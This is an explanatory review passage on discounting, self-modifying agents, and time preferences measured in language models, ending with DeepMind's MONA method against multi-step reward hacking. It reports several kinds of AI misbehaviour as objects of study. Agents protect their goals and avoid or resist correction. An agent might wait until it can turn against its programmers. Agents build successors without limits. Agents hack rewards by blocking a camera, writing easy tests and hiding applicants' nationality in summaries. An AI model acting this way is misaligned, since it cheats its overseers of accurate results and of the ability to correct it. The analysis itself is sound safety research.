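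In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) uses the fifth premise against what he considers the best defence of discounting, that people may care less about their distant future because "there is less of you around to have it". The standard version of this defence appeals to two relations between a person now and the same person later. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories and intentions, and psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. Ahmed argues that if both relations count as reasons to care about the future, they can justify only an exploitable kind of discounting.

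A model shows how two such reasons could together make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose that connectedness halves every year, continuity never fades, and each provides half of a person's concern for their present self. The weights on this year and the next two are then 1, 3/4 and 5/8. The person prefers 80 now to 100 in a year, which is worth 75. But they prefer 100 in two years, worth 62.5, to 80 in one year, worth 60. They will reverse the second preference a year later, because they will then measure both relations from their self at that time. If only connectedness counted, and it always faded at the same rate, their weights would be exponential and they would keep to their plans.

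### The case for exponential weights, and changing selves

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives another argument for exponential discounting, besides the exploitation argument. It starts from two principles about what should matter to a rational person. The first is that an event's distance from the present shouldn't matter, so preferences between two dated rewards shouldn't change as the dates approach. This gives time consistency. The second is that the calendar date shouldn't matter in itself, which gives time invariance. Together the principles imply stationarity and, with the usual axioms for rational choice, exponential weights.

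The derivation doesn't fix the discount rate, which could be zero. Many philosophers have held that only zero is rational. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, describes this as part of the self-interest theory of rationality, which requires people to care equally about all parts of their future. Deriving a rate of zero from the two principles would require the further assumption that the time between two rewards doesn't matter either. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer it even if the blue car came today and the red one in a hundred years.

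People have good reasons to care about birthdays and about dates when they expect to be dead, and these seem to be counterexamples to the principle about calendar dates. Its defenders can treat them as facts about the outcomes. On this view, champagne on a birthday is a better outcome than champagne on another day, so the agent can value the two differently without discounting by date.

The principle behind time consistency faces a more serious objection, because people change. Someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream and now prefers coffee isn't irrational, and their old preference gives them no reason to order chocolate today. If a person's selves at different times can differ as much as two people do, it isn't obvious why the later self should carry out the earlier one's plans. The earlier self would also need a justification for binding the later one, just as one person would for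 binding another.

On this view, the trader who profits from the hyperbolic agent still differs from an ordinary dealer who buys from one person and sells to another with different tastes, because people who trade with a dealer normally gain and here both selves lose. On Monday the agent ends up with 6.75 instead of 8, and on Tuesday it has 15.50 instead of the 16 it would have had without any trades. Both selves lose because the agent on Monday wrongly predicts what it will do on Tuesday. One person who misjudged another could lose money in the same way, so the exploitation argument is a stronger objection to naivety than to inconsistent weights.

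The waste in the three-step example is harder to explain away, because it occurs even though the agent predicts its own behaviour perfectly and never meets a trader. But if the agent's selves are like separate people, this is the familiar problem of two people who would both gain from an agreement they can't enforce, which can happen even when both are rational.

The comparison with separate people is most convincing when experience has changed what the agent values. But a hyperbolic agent can reverse on Tuesday a choice it made on Monday without having learned anything new or changed its tastes or discounting formula. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* treats such reversals as the real worry about inconsistency, since only the current day has changed. It also accepts that the case for exponential discounting may hold only for agents whose preferences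 are otherwise stable.

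## What each agent would turn itself into

An agent that can rewrite its own program can control its later selves more directly than with fines or ropes, because it can change what they want. Self-modification is any action that changes an agent's own future policy, goals or discount weights. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any agent would use this ability to protect its goals, since they are more likely to be achieved if its later selves still pursue them.

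Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or goals it will have at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, and its goals don't count a change in itself as good or bad. Its behaviour then depends on how it predicts the effects of a change and which goals it uses to judge them.

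### Three ways to judge a rewrite

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the program lets the agent type a command that replaces the agent's own goals with a rule giving every situation the highest possible score, 1.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goals it will have at that step. With γ = 0.99, typing the command is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, the most any plan could be worth, so the agent types it. After that, all chess moves are equally good to it, and in the worst case it cares only about preventing anyone from restoring its old goals.

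An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but predicts its later actions as if its present policy will still choose them. It expects to play the same chess whether or not it types the command, so it is indifferent to typing it and might do so by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts that its altered self would play carelessly and win fewer games, so it leaves its goals alone. It might still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

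The theorem assumes a realistic agent whose first policy is the best one by its original goals. Every policy the agent later installs will also act as well as possible by those goals in every situation the agent actually reaches. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

The proof moves forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far but now installs a policy that would do worse than the original one after some observation. By the original goals, its choice is worth the expected value of

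reward now + γ × (value of what the installed policy does next).

Keeping the original policy gives the same reward now, at least as much value after every observation, and more after the observation where the new policy is worse. Installing the worse policy therefore contradicts the assumption that the agent was acting optimally. So the next policy is optimal too, and the same argument applies to the one after it.

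The argument works only if the observation in question has some chance of occurring, so Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, say that the theorem holds only with probability 1. But this qualification makes no difference, because both papers assume that the agent gives every observation some chance.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result, that an agent won't change its policy if it requires a definite gain before making any change. This holds even for ignorant agents, because they never expect a gain from changing themselves, though without that requirement they may change when two options tie. Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds for realistic agents however they break ties.

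The theorem also assumes that a change of goals has no direct effect on the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an exception, in which an agent changes its goals to convince others that it will cooperate. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that others can blackmail, and that might benefit from adopting a visible dislike of giving in.

### Where the proof needs consistent weights

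In both results, the value of a plan is the reward now plus γ times the value of the rest of the plan, with the same γ at every step. Hibbard allows other discount functions elsewhere in the paper but uses a constant γ for self-modification.

Hibbard's proof shows what the constant does. Suppose the agent would gain by installing a new policy. After some observation, the new policy must then be worth more than the old one:

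reward + γ × (value of the new policy's next choice) > reward + γ × (value of the old policy's next choice).

Hibbard cancels the reward and γ from both sides, which implies that the new policy makes a more valuable choice than the old one. This is impossible because the old policy always makes the most valuable choice available.

Suppose instead that the agent weights rewards by their delay, with any list of weights w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on. At time t, it values the rewards that follow at

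w(1)·r(t+1) + w(2)·r(t+2) + w(3)·r(t+3) + …

One step later, its next self maximises

w(0)·r(t+1) + w(1)·r(t+2) + w(2)·r(t+3) + …

If each weight is γ times the one before it, the first sum is γ times the second, so both sums rank the choices the same way. With any other weights, the sums don't differ by a constant factor, and the later self's best choice by its own weights can be worse by the earlier self's. This happens when the hyperbolic agent takes 16 on Tuesday after planning on Monday to wait for 30.

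The proof also works if γ varies by date, provided the agent uses the same value for a given date at every age. With a fixed end date, γ is 1 up to the last step and then 0. Once it is 0, the proof doesn't restrict what the agent installs.

### Freezing the present weights

Suppose the agent's weights are inconsistent and it knows this. Its present weights are column k of the discount matrix. Let V* be the value of its best plan under those weights. Nothing its later selves do can produce a result worth more than V* by the same weights. If the agent gives column k to all its later selves, they will want to carry out the best plan, and the agent gets V*. No other rewrite of itself can do better, though some may do equally well.

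An agent that does this has frozen its weights. It needs to do so only once, because a matrix that uses the same column at every later time is always consistent, as Lattimore and Hutter note. From then on, the agent meets the theorem's premise and has a reason to protect its new weights.

Miller and Yampolskiy's formula 1/(1 + t + m), described earlier, freezes a hyperbolic agent's weights, because m counts the time since the rewrite. They also consider whether the agent might accept its later self's different choices, and answer that an agent content with those choices would already have the later self's preferences, so it wouldn't be inconsistent.

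In the collecting game described earlier, a naive agent with a two-step window waits forever and gets 0. If it freezes its weights at step 1, it permanently gives full weight to steps 1 and 2 and none to later steps. At step 2, it therefore ignores the 3/4 available at step 3 and collects 2/3 as planned.

The rewrite is worth less than 2/3 to an agent that foresees the problem, because such an agent could take 1/2 immediately. It would therefore give up at most 1/6 for the rewrite. In the equilibrium where it would collect at step 2 anyway, the rewrite is worth nothing.

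An agent that expects to procrastinate also can't put off rewriting itself until step 2, because it would then freeze a window covering steps 2 and 3 and collect at step 3, to which it gives no weight at step 1.

### What each scheme becomes

The table shows the result for an agent that freezes its weights at time k. The gains are not guaranteed, because an inconsistent agent loses nothing in an environment that never makes it change its plans.

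| Scheme | Can it gain? | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving window of H steps | yes | fixed end date at k + H − 1 |
| Hyperbolic | yes | date-based weights 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | yes | exponential after the first step |
| A γ that changes with age | yes | exponential, with γ fixed at γ(k) |
| Repeated episodes | no | fixed end date at the end of the episode, if it changes at all |
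| Exponential | no | the same |
| Fixed end date | no | the same |
| Power | no | the same |

The last three schemes don't change because their later columns are already multiples of the present one.

Freezing a moving window turns it into a fixed horizon. The fund program described earlier, which never paid anything out, would pay out about 12.4 units in all if it froze its ten-step window at step 1. It would also stop accumulating resources after four steps. But a designer who wanted a permanent fund manager would be left with a program that gives no weight to anything that happens after step 10. If it can still modify itself then, it will be indifferent between all possible changes.

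Freezing has the opposite effect on a hyperbolic agent, which grows more patient over time once it stops restarting its discount curve. The online post *a hypothesis concerning discounting* describes this change. An agent with complete control over its later selves doesn't need to compromise with them, but people lack that control, and the post suggests that they might compromise on a single discount rate instead.

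Freezing can also undo a limit that looked tight. The agent described earlier averages two exponential curves, with a 99 percent share for γ = 0.9 and a 1 percent share for γ = 0.999. At the start, its whole future is worth about 20 steps of full reward. If it restarts its curve at every step, that figure never changes. If it freezes the curve, the γ = 0.9 part fades, and after 100 steps its future is worth about 997 steps of reward, just short of the 1,000 at which it would give up a step of reward to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of shutdown.

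A designer who wants an agent to become more patient with experience has the reverse problem. If γ is due to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, a young agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to fix γ at 0.5 permanently. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that are supposed to learn their goals. If learning would change the utility function by which a realistic agent judges the future, the agent will want to become one that doesn't learn.

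When episodes repeat, the agent has no preferences about later ones, so it gains nothing by freezing its weights and has no reason to preserve the goals it will have then. It would let an outsider replace its goals for the next episode in exchange for 0.01 units of reward at the last step of the current one.

### Why an agent might leave its weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an inconsistent agent might not rewrite itself, or at least not at first. The simplest is that its creators may have locked its goals, perhaps because they believed those goals were already good for humanity.

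The agent might also dislike the change itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare the agent to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but would mind sometimes coming second to strangers. They might refuse a treatment that would stop them minding, because it would change too much of who they are. For the hyperbolic agent on Monday, freezing raises the value of its future from 8 to 10, so it would decline to freeze if it disliked the change by more than 2.

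Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an extremely capable system racing to claim distant resources before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. At first, it might lose too much by taking even the few nanoseconds needed to rewrite its preferences. But postponing the rewrite also has a downside, because each later self would freeze different weights. If the hyperbolic agent waits until Tuesday, it loses the whole gain of 2.

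An agent still under human control might postpone the change for another reason. If it is waiting until it is strong enough to turn against its programmers, rewriting its preferences could warn them of what it can do.

The agent may also be able to bind a later self by reducing that self's intelligence or distorting its information, so that the later self does better by following the old plan than by trusting its own judgment. This works only if the earlier self can foresee the situations that will arise, and a weakened self may make bad decisions. If it works, the agent behaves much as if it had frozen its weights.

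The last reason is that frozen weights depend on a clock, and clocks that move differently can show different times. In relativity, less time passes for a fast-moving traveller than for someone who stays at home. Suppose a frozen hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 per day sends a copy of itself to another star, and the copy returns after 100 days at home but only 10 days by its own clock. The agent at home now values tomorrow at about 99 percent of today, and the copy values it at about 92 percent, so they may want different things. Two copies of an exponential agent would still have the same γ.

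A possible clock error can also weaken a fixed end date. Suppose an agent thinks its end date has passed but sees a 1 percent chance that its clock is fast and the date is still ahead. In the other 99 percent of cases all its options are worth zero, so only the 1 percent case affects its choice. The agent therefore keeps working, and guarding against shutdown, as if the date were still ahead.

### Successors without a limit

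The theorem guarantees that a realistic agent's changes are harmless when judged by its own goals. If the agent has a fixed end date, those goals cover nothing after that date. This matters when the agent builds another agent to help it, or rewrites itself so thoroughly that the result is effectively a new agent.

According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent has a reason to avoid successors whose reward function is materially different, meaning that it leads them to choose actions that no longer maximise the original reward. In the paper's simulations, the agent declined every change that would have made its reward function materially different. For an agent with a fixed end date, no difference in behaviour after that date is material.

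Suppose the laundry robot has 600 steps to do its task and can build one of two helpers. Both would fold the same laundry by step 600, but one would stop caring about laundry at that point and the other never would. The robot values them equally, so if the unlimited helper took one step less to build, the robot would build that one. The timer described earlier, which penalises the robot for failing to shut down, prevents this only if the shutdown check includes a search for helpers.

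The robot does have a reason to limit its helper if an unlimited one would affect the laundry. An unlimited helper might spend its first five steps securing electricity for the following year. If the robot would lose 5 units of reward as a result, it would give up to 5 units to build a helper with a limit. So the agent gives a successor its own end date only when a successor without one would do worse before that date.

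An exponential agent has some reason to control its successor at every distance, but that reason becomes very weak as the distance grows. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, all rewards from step 2,000 onwards are together worth at most about 0.0000002 units to the agent now. It won't give up more than that to prevent its successor's goals from changing at step 2,000.

### Small mistakes that grow

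The agents discussed so far in this section maximise value perfectly. Tětek and colleagues study agents that choose slightly wrongly, and show that self-modification can turn a small mistake into a complete loss.

They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the value it expects is at most ε below the best possible. Suppose such an agent can modify itself, discounts exponentially and gets rewards between 0 and 1. At step t, the value it has lost from then on, compared with keeping its original policy, is on average at most

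min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

A loss of δ at step t counts for γ^(t−1)·δ at step 1. The agent's total loss at step 1 is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The loss at step t also can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the value of receiving full reward forever.

The possible loss grows because each self discounts its successor's mistakes. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can install a policy 0.0111 below the best at the next step, because it discounts that loss to 0.01. Its successor can then install a policy 0.0123 below the best, and so on. The possible loss is about 0.6 at step 40 and 5 at step 60, and reaches the maximum of 10 after about 67 steps. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 917 steps to reach the maximum of 100.

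Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. Suppose it can choose a reward of 1 or 0 at every step. With γ = 0.9, it could take the 1 for 66 steps and then turn into an agent that always takes the 0. Discounted to step 1, the lost reward is 0.9^66/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.0096, so the agent still meets the standard of 0.01.

If an agent couldn't modify itself and its fixed policy was within 0.01 of the best in every situation, then from any point on it would lose at most 0.01 compared with the best policy.

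The loss is always small as the agent weighs it at step 1, but it matters to a designer who cares about the distant future and chose a low γ only to make planning easier. It also matters to a designer who chose a low γ to limit the agent's ambitions, because the agent's later policies don't have to keep that γ. By the time the possible loss reaches its maximum, the agent could have turned itself into one that barely discounts the future. A lower γ limits the agent's concern for the future more tightly, but the agent can drift away from that limit sooner.

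The bound is an average over what the agent might observe, and its loss in an unlikely case can be much larger. With γ = 0.9, suppose that one observation has a probability of 0.001 and that the agent installs a policy that gets no reward after it. The agent then loses 9 units if it makes that observation, but only 0.009 on average, so it is still within 0.01 of the best. (Tětek and colleagues give an example like this but swap the rare observation and the common one.)

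Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If an agent maximises perfectly but has a slightly wrong idea of its rewards or its environment, it has no reason to make that error worse. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in every reward lowers the value it achieves by at most 0.2 at any age, and an error of 0.01 in its predictions lowers it by at most about 1.65.

Tětek and colleagues emphasise that these are worst cases and that real agents may do much better. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it. An agent that made random mistakes, or that took its own fallibility into account, might deteriorate more slowly or not at all.

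### Resisting correction

If people could correct the agent, they might stop such a decline early. But the reasoning that leads a realistic agent to protect its goals also gives it a reason to stop others from changing them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of their result, since designers may have specified the original goals wrongly.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem using a simulated agent that moves objects to a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that foresees the effect of the correction and judges that effect by its current reward function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

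The same applies to a limit on the agent's concern for the future. If an agent earns 1 unit a step and has an end date at step 1,000, it could lose 500 units, by its present weights, if that date moved to step 500. It has no reason to resist a later date if its work before step 1,000 would stay the same. But the fund program with an end date at step 10 would resist an extension to step 20. After the change, it would reinvest everything for the first fourteen steps, so it would lose the 12.4 units it had planned to pay out by step 10.

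An agent that ignores future changes to its goals doesn't resist them. In the example with rocks and diamonds, it plans as if its present reward function would always guide its actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user, and after the correction it collects diamonds. Such an agent wouldn't freeze a moving window either, because it already expects to carry out its present plan. A designer who wants the window to keep moving could therefore use one, but it would procrastinate in the collecting game and wouldn't protect its goals from accidents.

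A designer may be able to influence this by choosing the learning algorithm. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best actions will follow. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that take the changes into account.

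An agent can also become harder to correct without trying to. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict that researchers identified in 2025, in which changes that improve an agent's performance now can damage its ability to learn later. It might then accept feedback willingly but no longer learn the right lesson from it.

Present-day AI agents don't always preserve the values people give them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave coding agents written statements of values and, in some runs, let them revise the statements as they worked. The agents made their statements longer and more specific to the task. The gap between the highest and lowest average final scores among the six groups was three times as large when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them.

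These results don't contradict the theorem. If an agent's real aim is a high score and it treats the written values as advice on how to get one, rewriting those values serves its aim. To predict from the theorem what a trained system would do to itself, we would need to know the system's actual goals and how it weighs the future.

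## Time preferences and horizons in trained systems

Nobody writes down the discount weights of a system that learns from data, so researchers have to infer them from its choices. As in the example of the $100 and $110, choices made on a single day test only stationarity. To test consistency, researchers have to offer the same choices again later.

### Asking the same people twice

Halevy ran the full test on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They met every week for class, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. Each student chose between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 paid a week later. In one list the $100 was available immediately, and in another it came after four weeks. Four weeks later, the students chose again between an immediate $100 and a larger sum the following week. The amounts at which a student switched to the later payment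 are the x, y and z in the three questions described earlier.

The students knew they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide which answer counted. Some might have given the same answer twice just to hedge against the toss, so Halevy ran a second version with a five-week gap, in which the students didn't know what the later session would involve and only their later choices counted. The results were similar.

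| Pattern of answers | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent | Main version (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = y = z | yes | yes | yes | 35% | 37% |
| x = y, z differs | yes | no | no | 21% | 20% |
| y = z, x differs | no | no | yes | 13% | 5% |
| x = z, y differs | no | yes | no | 10% | 10% |
| all three differ | no | no | no | 21% | 27% |

Nearly half the students in the main version were consistent, or 60 percent if we ignore differences of a dollar. A researcher who had only the first day's answers and assumed that the stationary students were the consistent ones would have been wrong about 40 of the 117.

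Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 had become less patient than they had planned when the date arrived, but 24 had become more patient, so they didn't all give in to temptation. Some may have been short of cash. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in one of the $100 lists, only four gave time-invariant answers, as one would expect if their need for money varied from month to month.

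Part of this test is easier with a language model. A researcher can put the same question to the same model in a new conversation a month later, and apart from random variation in its answers, nothing will have changed. If the question mentions delays but no dates, the model is time-invariant almost by construction, so a preference that isn't stationary implies a later reversal. This holds only for new conversations, because an agent in the middle of a long task has a record of its earlier plans, which might lead it to stick to them.

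### Money now or money later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 paid after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the multiple M of $1,000 at which a model would be indifferent between the two options, and took 1/M as the model's weight on money received after that delay. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights.

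A hyperbolic discount curve closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of a discount curve doesn't show this by itself. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 per month gives a payment five years away about 1.6 percent of its full weight, while an exponential agent that discounts by 1 percent a month gives it about 55 percent. The hyperbolic shape does suggest that the model would reverse some of its choices if someone asked again in a new conversation when the payments were closer.

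A second study, *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on whether GPT-4o has a stable discount curve. The researchers gave 12 models lists of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to return only the number of the first choice at which it would take the later payment. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

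GPT-4o's answers to the same question were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the model to a random number generator. Grok-3 and Gemma, by contrast, gave the same answer in every trial. The researchers also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, which could change the discount factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply even when told to be future-oriented.

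The two findings about GPT-4o may be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one simple choice at a time, swapped the order of the options and combined many answers, so noise in individual answers could average out into a smooth curve. Mazyaki and colleagues gave the model the harder task of working through a whole list and reporting one number, and the sums were trivial. But if the curve appears only after averaging, it does not reliably predict what the model will do on any one occasion.

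Newer models seem to answer more reliably. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. With a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted a smaller premium for waiting than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and its answers were more regular.

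Small models can discount in the wrong direction. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, required less compensation for longer delays, even when it could reason before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as expected, but discounted short delays only weakly.

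This study can't show whether the larger model's curve is exponential or hyperbolic. The researchers fitted a formula in which the required premium changes by the same amount with each extra day of delay. That formula is hyperbolic if the premium starts at zero, so the fit would have produced a roughly hyperbolic curve whatever the model's real preferences were.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard 27-choice questionnaire that psychologists use with people. The models' hyperbolic discount rates were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment 100 days away keeps about 43 percent of its value for a person and at least 67 percent for a model. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model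 more patient, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

All these experiments used money, usually imaginary. Anyone who can borrow and lend should discount money at the market interest rate, so a model that recommends waiting for a good return may be giving sound financial advice. Its answers don't show how it would trade progress on its own task today against progress next week.

### Deadlines, and what happens inside the model

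Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can apply a fixed end date set by someone else. The models chose between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts set a deadline by which the result had to matter. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller investment could pay out in time.

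The main model studied, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without separate reasoning, chose the ten-year investment about half the time in these cases. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and little on the size of the payment. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models achieved this with a crude rule that failed when the deadlines were more distant.

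Telling a model to consider only the next two years therefore doesn't reliably give it a two-year horizon. This is a failure of reasoning, much like the failures of limited lookahead described earlier, and provides little evidence about the model's preferences.

Qwen3-4B had a fairly stable preference between the options when the prompt gave no deadline, and the researchers looked inside the network for the source of that preference. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms numbers that represent the text so far. The researchers copied some of these numbers from a run with one prompt into a run with another to see which ones changed the choice. This and three other methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the upper part of the network. A simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term choices with 99.2 percent accuracy using only the numbers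 from layer 26.

Within these layers, time spans from seconds to centuries formed clusters ordered by length. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, this graded representation became a binary preference for the short or the long term.

The researchers could also shift that preference by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to layer 22 while the model was running. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but a slightly stronger addition made the text worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a similar pattern, derived from short-term and long-term answers, also shifts advice about taking money now or later, even though such advice was not used to find the pattern.

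Such methods might eventually let a designer adjust a trained model's patience directly. So far they shift the model's choices towards sooner or later outcomes in general. They don't set a weight for each delay, and nobody has used them to impose a limit beyond which the model gives outcomes no weight.

### Waiting for the second marshmallow

None of these experiments asked a model to plan a choice and then offered it the same choice when the time came. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) comes closest. It adapts an experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or wait, and it received two if it waited through all 20.

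The researchers did 84,540 runs with eight models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025. In about one run in six, the agent gave up waiting and took the single marshmallow. Compared with agents told to act as adults, those told to act as children had 8.65 times the odds of giving up at any given step, and those told to act as seniors had 5.6 times the odds. Whether the agents could see what others were doing made almost no difference.

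Roughly two-thirds of the agents that gave up did so after first waiting for at least one step. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, but hyperbolic discounting can't explain it. With n steps to go and a weight of w(n) on a reward n steps away, the comparison is between

w(0) for taking one marshmallow now and 2·w(n) for waiting.

As the larger reward gets closer, n falls and the reward's weight w(n) rises, while the smaller reward is always immediate and keeps the weight w(0). Any agent whose weights fall with delay, and which waits at the first step, therefore has an even stronger reason to wait at every later step. The choice between $100 and $110 is different because both rewards get closer over time.

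Random variation could account for much of the late giving up. The models chose their words partly at random, and a 0.7 percent chance of giving up at each step would make about 12 percent of patient agents give up over the remaining 19 steps, which is close to the observed rate. Random variation can't be the whole explanation, because some models gave up mostly at the beginning and others had a second wave near the end.

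Agents' written explanations just before giving up also changed over time. Early on, 43 percent cited impulse or craving. Near the end, 16 percent did, while 42 percent weighed costs and benefits and 20 percent mentioned fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people write about self-control, since a language model has no willpower to exhaust.

The experiment therefore measures how reliably an agent sticks to a simple course of action, which matters for long tasks however the agent discounts future rewards. A test of time consistency would need two delayed rewards, as in Halevy's experiment. Researchers could repeat the choice with and without the agent's earlier answer in its memory, to separate the effect of its weights from the effect of remembering a plan.

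Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model minds if its preferences later change. They took pairs of outcomes where the model preferred one to the other, and asked it to rate a future in which that preference had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. This fits the prediction that an agent judging the future by its present goals will want to keep them. But the models only compared descriptions, and the researchers note that this doesn't show that models resist such changes in practice.

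### Training over short stretches

A developer who can't write a limit into a model's goals can still limit what its training rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes doing this to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, because each step can look harmless to the person checking it.

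Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action if it leads to high rewards later in the episode, so it can reinforce the early steps of such a hack. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", encourages an action only according to

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer. In a formal model of the incentives, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way gains nothing by controlling later states or rewards.

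In the simplest MONA experiment, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. If the honest route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 12, they earn 0.95 and 1.88 in total, so ordinary training favours the hack. With MONA, the step that blocks the camera gets no credit for the second box, and the overseer doesn't approve of it.

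The agent also needs approval to learn the task. The first steps towards a box earn no reward, and each carries a penalty of 0.01, so training on immediate reward alone would give the agent no incentive to take them.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and it scored well on these but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the thorough ones.

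In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and its decisions followed the tone. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

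The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based its approval on whether the copy made the right decision. The model being trained soon learned to hide the nationality in a way the copy would pick up. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend basing approval on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand.

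A developer can also choose an intermediate horizon and train each action on the rewards of the next few steps. On the grid, longer horizons made the camera hack more common, but they also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's judgment was poor. An intermediate horizon is a moving window, so the rewards in the current window depend on later actions, which the agent will choose to maximize reward over different windows. Farquhar and colleagues describe the effects as hard to predict, though probably milder than those of ordinary training. A one-step horizon avoids this problem because no later action falls inside the window.

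MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The model also has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer. The method also rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognise, such as the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players at the time. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

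*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines the grid experiment. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural network trained on this task, the ordinary agent used the hack in 91.5 percent of cases, while the MONA agent never used it and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of cases. This confirms the published figures but doesn't independently repeat the training.

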